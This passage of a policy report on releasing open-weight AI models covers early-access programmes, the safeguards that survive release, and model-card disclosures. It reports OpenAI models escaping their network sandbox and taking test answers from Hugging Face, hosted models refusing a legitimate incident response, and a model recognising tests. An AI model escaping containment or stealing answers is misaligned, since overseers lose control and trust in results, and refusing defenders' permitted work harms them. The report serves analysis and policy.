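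This result depends on attackers staying a full model generation behind for the whole window. Landolt and colleagues leave out theft and rival releases, the routes that Commey's λ represents. The 168-day figure is also imprecise, because it halves if the race involves one software flaw instead of two, and the success rates behind it are estimates from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1.

Anthropic tried early access with Project Glasswing, which started on April 7, 2026 and gave selected partners Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Well-staffed partners seem to have benefited a great deal. Landolt and colleagues cite a report that Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, and Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

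Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have been much slower. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings by early November and marked only 217 of them as fixed. That comparison is too harsh, partly because the public record covers only open-source software and omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Also, after five months, fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached the people who could fix them, because people have to check each finding before reporting it (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

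EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a fairer figure. It reported at the end of November that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about one in eight after almost eight months. Some of the rest may have patches that Anthropic hasn't confirmed, but a 90-day window would have been too short for many of these projects.

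Commey therefore recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source components. Milestones are better than a date alone, but a developer should also set a date for reviewing the decision, since some milestones may never be met. Early access makes most sense when no adequate substitute yet exists, the recipients maintain much of the exposed software, and they can get fixes to users quickly.

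### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 9 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to limit their network access, reached the internet and took test answers from Hugging Face's production database.

Hugging Face's security team then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the records to leading models through commercial services. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days,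 and running it there kept the stolen credentials in the records on the company's systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a later account from Hugging Face identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

This incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and it shows that an open model some months behind the frontier can do serious defensive work. One incident can't show how often such refusals happen. Nobody published a controlled comparison, so it's also unclear how much better or worse the hosted models would have done if they hadn't refused.

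There are remedies other than a public release. OpenAI has a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, but it added Hugging Face only after the intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, argues in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that an exception process is "not a fallback". He sensibly advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one, but Commey notes that the model on a defender's own servers need not be public. Providers could also set up an emergency mode for responders whose identity they have checked. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

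The incident is even weaker evidence on whether to publish a more capable model. GLM-5.2 had been public for about four weeks, and Hugging Face had the servers and staff to run it. It was adequate for this task, so withholding another model would have made little difference to Hugging Face. A small company without such servers might have been unable to run GLM-5.2, and publishing a larger model wouldn't have helped it either.

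Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, and CAISI found that its safeguards allow help with developing exploits. The incident supports having an American open model good enough for this kind of work, but it doesn't show that the model has to be at the frontier.

### Quantities nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that his analysis needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
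- how much time and money different defenders need to get one that they can legally use;
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into tested, working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection wider access produces, and how the cost of protecting systems compares with the cost of attacking them;
- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive records can stay inside the defender's systems.

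Project Glasswing provides some evidence of how long it takes to get working protection in place, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a single example of security teams' work being blocked. Developers could measure both properly by recording how quickly early recipients ship fixes and how often their own services refuse verified security teams. How long attackers take to find a substitute for a withheld model is much harder to measure, because successful thieves rarely disclose their thefts.

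Until better data exist, a developer can check whether its decision depends on a guess about how long attackers would need to get a substitute. If sophisticated attackers might need anywhere from three months to two years on average, their gain from release after one year ranges from 0.02 to 0.61 (with q = 1). If release looks right at one end of that range and wrong at the other, the developer doesn't know enough to justify release on the grounds that attackers will soon have a substitute anyway. Commey also recommends that developers reopen the decision when a new foreign model appears, the cost of running models falls sharply, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised.

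## Choosing safeguards that remain after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban accounts or filter outputs, and attackers can cheaply remove the model's refusal training. The remaining protection comes from dangerous knowledge the model never learned, from training that makes dangerous abilities harder to restore, and from defences elsewhere in society, such as checks on DNA orders. The developer also chooses which model to publish and when.

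Some developers also publish a filter as a separate model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a written safety policy. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can switch off an add-on filter, though such filters still help honest businesses prevent accidents and deter some unskilled people from misuse.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training text so that an attacker has less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with sensitive biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

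Their filter had two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Almost 92% of documents passed at this point because they contained fewer than two listed terms.
2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, read the rest and removed those on dangerous topics, so that ordinary biology could stay.

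The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist caught, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of that stage's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the sensitive topics and showed no loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those post-training methods.

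Computing power would not be much of an obstacle to an attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost under $200 at $5 per chip-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a seven-figure budget, could afford thousands of such runs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. They used a fairly harmless stand-in dataset, which cost more than $200,000 to make along with the related tests. But one capable team could collect the data and then share the retrained model with everyone else.

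The experiment was also small. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work. (On the original set of questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed those that other models could guess without seeing the question.)

### Search tools and the gpt-oss result

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. A filtered model with a search tool can look for such passages itself.

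O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might provide little uplift. This is a fair point about facts that are easy to find and understand, but a capable model could help a novice work out which papers matter and how to combine them. Filtering therefore protects best against the misuse of knowledge that is hard to find online.

The researchers also tried "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the documents they were given. However, none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

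OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI reused the hazard filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They conclude that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins" and suggest that attackers might not gain much quickly by adding biology text back, though they did not test this.

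These results are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues. An important fact often appears in many documents, so it may remain in a dataset that has been cut in half. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly and compared models with the same design, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also raises the possibility that a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Nobody has yet published a controlled test of thorough filtering on a model near the frontier, so developers should not assume that the small-model results will carry over.

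Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Biology depends heavily on specific findings, such as which conditions make an experiment work, which a model usually learns from particular documents. Hacking relies more on general programming skill. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the same base model, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the gains came from later training, and hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks, so the growth was not entirely accidental. A developer could leave out such tasks, but it's unclear how much of the ability would still develop from training on ordinary programming.

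### Training that resists tampering

Other methods try to protect knowledge or refusals already in the model. In a common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this many times. The developer hopes that a real attacker would then have to do almost as much work as training a new model.

Inventors of these methods have reported resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have usually found that the best methods last only several hundred steps. Inventors tend to test against a few chosen attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the settings until something works.

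*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the fairest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most effective settings in each case. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant, specific and convincing). Attacks counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a broken model is little use to an attacker. In every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

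One defence, called TAR, helped somewhat, lowering the worst score for a Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But the protected model scored only about 18% on the test of general ability, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, so few legitimate users would choose it. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and very little harmful data, the best-tuned defence reduced one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence slightly reduced the damage from well-meaning fine-tuning. Tamper resistance may therefore be worth having against accidents and casual misuse, provided it doesn't make the model much worse, but it is not a good reason to publish a model that would otherwise exceed the developer's ceiling.

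Most of these models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. The study tested refusals, so it doesn't contradict the findings on filtered knowledge. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes training against stronger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode when an attacker continues the attack.

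### Removing a capability from a finished model

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability late may want to delete it. "Unlearning" methods try to do this, but Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it. They also report that very little further training can bring the knowledge back. Even a successful deletion may not be enough, because users can put the missing information in their prompts.

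O'Brien and colleagues mixed false documents about dangerous biology into the final stage of training, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The filtered models often scored higher on the sensitive questions after this training, perhaps because the false documents still taught them to recognise plausible answers.

A more promising idea is to train the model so that a dangerous ability develops in a separate module, which the developer then leaves out of the published version. Vetted scientists could use the full version through a hosted service, so legitimate research would lose less. Researchers have shown this only at small scale, and the developer must decide before training begins which abilities to separate.

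### Delays, stages and weaker models

Hosted access keeps the developer in control while it learns how people use the model. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with a limited group of users, widens to monitored public access, and may end with published weights. Before that last step, customers can fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Hosted fine-tuning gives a misuser more scope than ordinary access does, but the company can still monitor it and cut people off. (Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it benefits commercially from this stage.)

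Each stage should teach the developer something. Early users can look for flaws in their own software, and vetted researchers can study the weights under controlled conditions. Public use shows which kinds of misuse people attempt. Thinking Machines says that moving to the next stage should depend on the evidence, and that a model may never reach the last one. But it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. Without such conditions, the stages could just delay a release the company has already decided to make.

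Thinking Machines used a shorter process for its own first models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that Inkling's weights were available at launch and that those of the smaller Inkling-Small would follow after testing. Inkling-Small's weights were public by the end of the month.

Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was also short. When the company announced the delay, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 versions that other people had compressed to run on less hardware.

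Publishing a smaller or older model is the simplest way to limit what an attacker gets. Thinking Machines relied partly on this for Inkling, which is not among the most capable models. It found that even copies trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new uplift in the dangerous areas it tested. Research cited by Tse and colleagues also suggests that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grows with size, so removing a small model's refusals exposes less dangerous ability. However, more people can run a small model.

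However, an older model's abilities can still improve with further training. GLM-5.2 was already public when Z.ai made the same base model much better at hacking. Another well-funded team might have done something similar with the published weights. A developer that plans to release an older model should therefore test how capable it becomes after further training with current methods.

### DNA screening and other outside defences

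Defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, also work against misuse of models from other countries. Bengio and colleagues describe screening in which a supplier checks both the requested sequence and the customer, so it can refuse an order even if the customer already has a complete set of instructions.

Screening does not stop an attacker who gets the material some other way. A careless supplier can also undermine careful ones, especially since the Action Plan's proposed requirement covers only federally funded buyers. Lawful laboratories would face extra paperwork, and occasional delays when a harmless order looks suspicious.

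When two defences fail independently, their effects multiply. If filtering prevented half of would-be attackers from producing a workable plan, and screening stopped 80% of those who then tried to order DNA, only one in ten would get through. In practice the failures are likely to overlap, because someone skilled enough to restore the filtered knowledge is also more likely to know how to obtain materials.

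Other measures limit the damage after an attack begins. For biological attacks, Bengio and colleagues list early detection networks and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. For hacking, they list stronger login security, segmented networks and offline backups. They also warn that there is little evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-assisted attacks. A developer should count only the defences that already exist, because it cannot build most new ones itself or recall the weights if others fail to build them.

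### Comparing the options

| Option | Whom it stops | Cost to legitimate users | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | people without specialist data or good sources to search | possibly weaker help with related biology | how much text the developer removed, and scores after retraining, with and without search |
| Tamper-resistant training | casual attackers and users who weaken safeguards by accident | sometimes a large loss of general ability | results from outside attackers who choose their own methods |
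| Withholding a capability | people who can't retrain the model or supply the missing information | no private copy of the full model for specialists | whether the model relearns the ability faster than one that never had it |
| Hosted access first | misusers whom the service detects, until the weights are public | less privacy and no offline use | written conditions for each stage, and records of misuse |
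| Delayed weights | people with no substitute, for as long as the delay lasts | a wait | what testers found during the delay, and what changed as a result |
| A smaller or older model | anyone who needs frontier ability | a less capable tool | a worst-case test using current methods, compared with the best public models |
| DNA screening | buyers who order from suppliers that screen | identity checks and some delays | the share of suppliers that screen, and results of authorised test orders |

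The reviewer needs more than the published weights for some of these checks. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results. A developer could show these details to an outside reviewer in confidence if publishing them would help attackers.

Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't fix a finished model that turns out to exceed the developer's ceiling, and tamper-resistant training is currently too weak to fix one. The developer would have to keep the model hosted, publish a weaker one or retrain on cleaner data. If the danger is hacking, a period of hosted access may be enough if defenders use it to fix their software. If the danger is biological, retraining is more likely to be worth the cost because defences take much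 longer to build.

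## Checking the safety documents of American releasers

Outsiders judging a decision to publish weights depend mostly on what the company discloses about its tests. Zhang describes the model card, a document that accompanies a release, as the main way to disclose a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. OpenAI's August 2025 card for gpt-oss gives far more evidence about dangerous abilities than the cards Meta and Thinking Machines published with stronger models a year later.

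### The same questions for each release

In the table, "not reported" means that the developer's documents don't mention something, though the developer may still have done it. "Unclear" means that the answer may be in a linked document. The table leaves out Google's Gemma, Arcee AI's Trinity and Ai2's Olmo models, any successor to gpt-oss, and any open weights from xAI, Microsoft or Reflection AI, so it doesn't show how their documents compare.

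| Question | gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, June 2026) | Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a model card on release day? | yes | probably | yes | probably |
| Did the developer test biological danger? | yes, with scores | unclear | yes, without scores | yes, with scores |
| Did it test hacking danger? | yes, with scores | unclear | yes, without scores | rating inferred from another model |
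| Did it fine-tune the model for harm? | yes, removing refusals and training dangerous skills | unclear | removed refusals only | not reported |
| Were there outside safety testers? | yes | unclear | yes, named after release | not reported |
| Did it compare the danger with existing open models? | yes, in biology | unclear | yes, without scores | yes, in biology |
| Did it state a threshold? | High, with no pass mark published | unclear | no fixed level | "moderate" risk, defined elsewhere |
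| Did it give a reason for release? | yes | in a separate fact sheet | mostly after release | yes |
| Score on hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 87.2% and 89.5% | 83.5% |
| Score on fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 62.4% | 71.9% | 77.6% and 80.2% | 76.0% |

("Probably" means that the card gives the model's release date but not its own. The gpt-oss scores are for the larger of two models.)

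The companies ran the capability tests with somewhat different settings, so gaps of a few points mean little. Even so, gpt-oss has the lowest score in both rows and the fullest safety document.

This is partly because gpt-oss was closer to the best models of its day. OpenAI's card shows it approaching o4-mini, a closed model from the same year. In July 2026, by contrast, Inkling was 17 points behind the closed Claude Fable 5 at fixing software, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). It's reasonable to test a weaker model less, but being behind the frontier is only a rough guide to how much testing a model needs, because an attacker gets the same help from a published model whether or not a better closed one exists.

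Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) also gives scores on a broad index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Inkling scored 41, Inkling-Small 40 and Nemotron 3 Ultra 38. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) put Muse Glimmer at 35 and Muse Spark 1.2, which was then a closed model, at 57.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October, as Muse Spark Open. It is probably far more capable than any model in the table, so it most needed a full safety document on release day, but Meta only promised to publish one later.

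### OpenAI's gpt-oss card

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) devotes about 13 of its more than 30 pages to the severe dangers that the company's framework tracks. Those pages describe each test and give the results, in several cases with scores for human experts. An appendix lists the outside experts' recommendations that OpenAI adopted and those it rejected. Few companies would volunteer the rejected ones, and including them lets readers judge whether the objections were serious.

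The card also restates OpenAI's standard for testing open models, which is that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". That is a good standard for judging other companies' cards, because it requires testing the model an attacker would use.

A reader can conclude that a skilled team tried to make gpt-oss dangerous and that the resulting model was not far ahead of other open models in biology. But OpenAI kept its thresholds private, so the reader has to trust its claim that the model stayed below High.

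The card has another gap. OpenAI released two models but tested only the larger one by fine-tuning it for harm. That was sensible, since the smaller model scored lower on most tests of general ability. However, the smaller model runs on as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can use it, and the card doesn't separately assess whether this wider access affects the risk.

OpenAI gives reasons for the release as well as reasons to think it safe. It hopes the models will help in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service, and it reports that the larger model did nearly as well as o3 in realistic health conversations. It also says it wants to raise safety standards among other developers. There is some sign that it succeeded, since Thinking Machines later credited OpenAI with the framework for its own fine-tuning tests.

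### Meta's Muse Glimmer card

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* is a more typical document. Most of it explains how to run the model or reports how well it does ordinary tasks. A short section rates the risk as "moderate or lower" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control (the danger that a model escapes human oversight). Meta tested for only the first and inferred the other two ratings.

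The biological and chemical results are the best part of the card:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Working with dangerous pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
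| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are open models of about the same size as Muse Glimmer, and Kimi K3 is a very large one. These are good comparisons because they cover both an attacker with a home computer and one with a rented server. Gemma 4 beat Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests, so a reader can conclude that Muse Glimmer adds little biological knowledge to what people could already run at home.

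The result on finding errors in laboratory procedures deserves more attention than Meta gives it. Muse Glimmer scored clearly higher than the two models of its own size and less than two points below Kimi K3, which has more than 90 times as many weights. OpenAI and its reviewers had treated this skill as one of the most important in judging gpt-oss. Meta says it also ran tests of the obstacles that stop real attackers, and that these supported the "moderate or lower" rating, but the card doesn't include the scores.

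Meta had earlier given gpt-oss-120b the first three tests in the table. Muse Glimmer scored about 4 points higher on pathogens, 6 lower on molecular biology and 4 lower on virology. These differences are roughly within Meta's margins of error, so Muse Glimmer has similar scores with about a quarter as many weights. It needs a 24-gigabyte graphics card, while gpt-oss-120b needs an 80-gigabyte chip. In 2025, OpenAI thought a model at about this level called for a worst-case test, but Meta's 2026 card for Muse Glimmer doesn't mention one. The higher baseline explains some of this change.

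Meta's hacking rating for Muse Glimmer, which it inferred from Muse Spark's, is less convincing. Meta built Muse Glimmer for long tasks in which a model plans, uses tools and recovers when a step fails. That training may have improved the skills that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests, but Muse Glimmer's overall score can't show whether it did. A direct test would not have been expensive, judging by UK AISI's costs for testing much larger models.

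The rating for loss of control has another problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, so Muse Spark's test results are an unreliable basis for rating any model, and Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly on Muse Spark's outputs.

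The card names no outside safety testers. Artificial Analysis had the model before the public did, but only to measure its general ability.

Meta was more open about Code World Model than about Muse Glimmer. It said that it had not run a malicious fine-tuning test on Code World Model and explained why. For Muse Glimmer, the reader can't tell whether Meta skipped the test, ran it without reporting the results, or reported them in another document.

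### Thinking Machines' two cards and later explanation

Of the cards that can be compared directly, Inkling's has the least information about danger. Its safety section is under 300 words, and one sentence describes how the company tested for biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking dangers. That sentence mentions internal tests, outside tests and copies of the model with their refusals suppressed, which are the right methods. The section concludes that Inkling poses no risk of "material uplift" beyond that of existing open models. It gives no dangerous-capability scores and doesn't name the outside testers.

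The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* the next day that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. He otherwise liked the release and was glad to see another American open model that could compete with the Chinese ones.

The card does include some safety scores among its general results. On FORTRESS, a test of requests that threaten national security or public safety, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores are useful to a business that plans to use the model as published, but they are almost no help in assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they measure how safely the model responds rather than what it can do.

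Two weeks later, the card for Inkling-Small repeated the same safety section almost word for word. It doesn't describe what the extra testing that delayed this model found. The omission matters because Inkling-Small needs less hardware than Inkling. It is nearly as capable overall, but its compressed version runs on a single Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling's needs four.

After both releases, Thinking Machines published a much better account in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It named the four outside organisations and what each had examined:

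- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable people, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking abilities.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

These organisations cover more kinds of harm than OpenAI's outside experts did for gpt-oss. However, Thinking Machines summarises their findings together, in a way that is hard to interpret. It writes that they found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second finding offers little reassurance about a model with open weights. A sentence from FAR.AI about its own results would have been more informative.

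The account also says that Thinking Machines made its harmful copies by training them to comply with dangerous requests. It doesn't describe training them to be better at dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with its own model. The results therefore show what an attacker could get cheaply and may underestimate what a well-funded one could get. The omission may not have mattered much in biology, where specialist training had added little to gpt-oss.

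Thinking Machines says it also considered whether the models would make dangerous abilities easier to use, because they are cheaper to run, easier to customise or able to handle images and sound. It answers that people could already download models at least as strong in these domains. There is some support for this. According to Thinking Machines' own figures, DeepSeek V4 Flash has about as many weights as Inkling-Small and an equal score on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, which had been public for about a month when Inkling came out, scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with Inkling's 63.8%. That skill matters a lot in hacking, so Inkling probably added little there.

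Image and audio input is harder to dismiss this way. A novice could photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, and GLM-5.2 can't help with that if it only reads text. Thinking Machines tested its models' responses to harmful requests that use images and audio, in 17 languages, but these tests mainly show whether the models refuse. The company doesn't report whether a model that can process images of an experiment would help someone carry it out.

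On release day, a reader could conclude only that Thinking Machines had run some tests and was satisfied with the results. The later account makes the decision to release look reasonable, though nobody outside the company can check how close the models came to adding risk. It also came out after the weights were public, as Meta's promised report on Muse Spark Open will. A report published after release can still help people decide whether to use a model, but it can't help anyone persuade the company to wait.

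Even publishing the document on release day, as OpenAI did, leaves no time for objections before the weights are out. A company could post its safety evidence a week or two earlier, perhaps while offering the model through its own service. Few competitors would gain much from the notice, and outside experts might find a serious mistake.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra and the missing answers

NVIDIA's (2026) long card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest open model, is the most detailed of the four on training data. It lists hundreds of datasets and the models that generated many of them. NVIDIA also publishes much of this data, its training recipes, and the settings for rerunning most of its benchmarks. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how Nemotron was made than about how any other model in the table was made.

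The table of benchmark results covers coding, reasoning, science, following instructions and long documents, but includes no test of biological or hacking danger. NVIDIA may still have run such tests, since it puts safety information in separate "subcards". But under NVIDIA's risk policy, relevant data from its risk evaluations goes into its model cards, and a reader of this card would reasonably expect to find some of it near the benchmark results.

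Readers have reason to want test scores because NVIDIA trained the model on several chemistry collections and on an in-house set called "Synthetic Malicious Code and Agentic Security". The dataset names alone don't show that the model learned anything dangerous, and a few scores would settle that question better. The security set may well have taught the model to recognise and refuse malicious code, and NVIDIA's technical report lists safety among the tasks used in the later stages of training.

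The card ends by calling trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility". It asks developers to address unforeseen misuse of their products and advises against bypassing the model's guardrails without putting similar ones in their place. This advice may influence a careful business, but someone planning an attack will ignore it.

In a separate document, *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA gives mainly economic reasons for publishing weights. AI agents make thousands of calls to a model, most of them routine, so customers benefit from models that are cheap to run and that they can adapt and host themselves. These are good reasons to want open models, but they have no bearing on whether this one is safe to publish.

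### Reasons for saying little

The most common reason for a short safety document is that the model isn't very capable. Meta writes that Muse Glimmer falls outside its framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Thinking Machines stresses that its models aren't the most capable at the frontier. To their credit, both companies tested for danger anyway.

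Low capability is a good reason to do less testing, provided that the company has measured the model's dangerous abilities and not just its general ones. This reason gets weaker over time if companies define low capability relative to their own best closed models, because those models improve too.

Companies also defend releases by comparing them with models that are already public. This is the main argument for Inkling and an important one for Muse Glimmer. It is reasonable for a single release, but readers can check it only if the company gives the scores. Meta gives them in its biology table, but Thinking Machines stated that its results were "in line with other open-weight models" without naming the models or saying how much the results differed.

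Other companies' tests are another substitute. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes guidance that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October for enterprises that use open-weight models. The guidance sets out the risks these businesses take on and ways to measure them. Scale AI then trained Nemotron models to behave more safely in four of those risk areas. On December 1, NVIDIA announced a related set of tools, Model Risk Bench, to help enterprises assess and address the risks of models.

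Customers need to test a model for their own purposes, because a bank and a defence agency face different problems. But a customer has little reason to check whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and by the time the customer runs any tests, the stranger can download the model too. Only the developer can test for catastrophic misuse before release, so it can't leave that testing to its customers.

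Neither Meta nor Thinking Machines gives cost as its reason, though it may well be one. A full worst-case study needs specialised data, outside experts and a team that knows how to train models for dangerous tasks, which is a lot to ask of a small company. NVIDIA's problem is the number of models it publishes. In August 2026 alone, it released five training checkpoints without announcing them. Writing a 30-page safety document for each would waste effort. A company could reasonably test the most capable model in a family thoroughly and then explain why the results cover the others.

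Cost is a poor reason to omit results that already exist. Thinking Machines had paid for its internal tests, outside testers and fine-tuning study before it released Inkling, and adding the scores to the card would have taken little extra work. Some biological details are too dangerous to publish, but Meta's table shows that a company can give scores without revealing the questions or answers.

The law probably doesn't require more for most of these models. Willison reports that Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, and it uses 41 billion weights at a time. By the usual estimate, its training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The same calculation gives about 7 × 10²⁴ for the main stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training. Both figures are about a tenth or less of the level at which California requires a published report, so the companies can largely decide how long these documents are.

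Some supporters of open models have broader reasons for releasing them. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as favouring "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Thinking Machines similarly argues that a few labs shouldn't hold all the expertise in training and deploying AI. These arguments would apply equally to a model that was too dangerous to publish, so they can't establish whether a particular model is safe.

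### What a short document could include

A safety document doesn't have to be as long as OpenAI's to be useful. Meta's biology table takes up less than half a page. With another page or two, a developer could add:

- hacking scores measured on the model itself;
- the same biological and hacking tests after removing the refusals;
- scores for the strongest open model and for the strongest one that runs on similar hardware;
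- the names of outside testers, what access they had and a sentence from each on what they found;
- the result that would have stopped the release;
- a list of important tests the company chose not to run, with its reasons.

The last item would take almost no effort and would remove most of the uncertainty about what "not reported" means. A page or two would not be enough for a model as capable as Muse Spark Open, because the releaser would need to explain the worst-case study itself.

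NVIDIA will have a chance to publish such a document in early 2027, when it plans to release Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in its next family. The companies contributing data and expertise to the family include new cybersecurity partners. Their help could make the model better at defending software, and the same skills could make it better at attacking software, so the card should include hacking scores on release day.

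## Testing whether competition with China lowers the bar

The claim to test is that Chinese open models lead American developers to publish weights with less testing or at higher risk than they otherwise would, or lead officials to let them.

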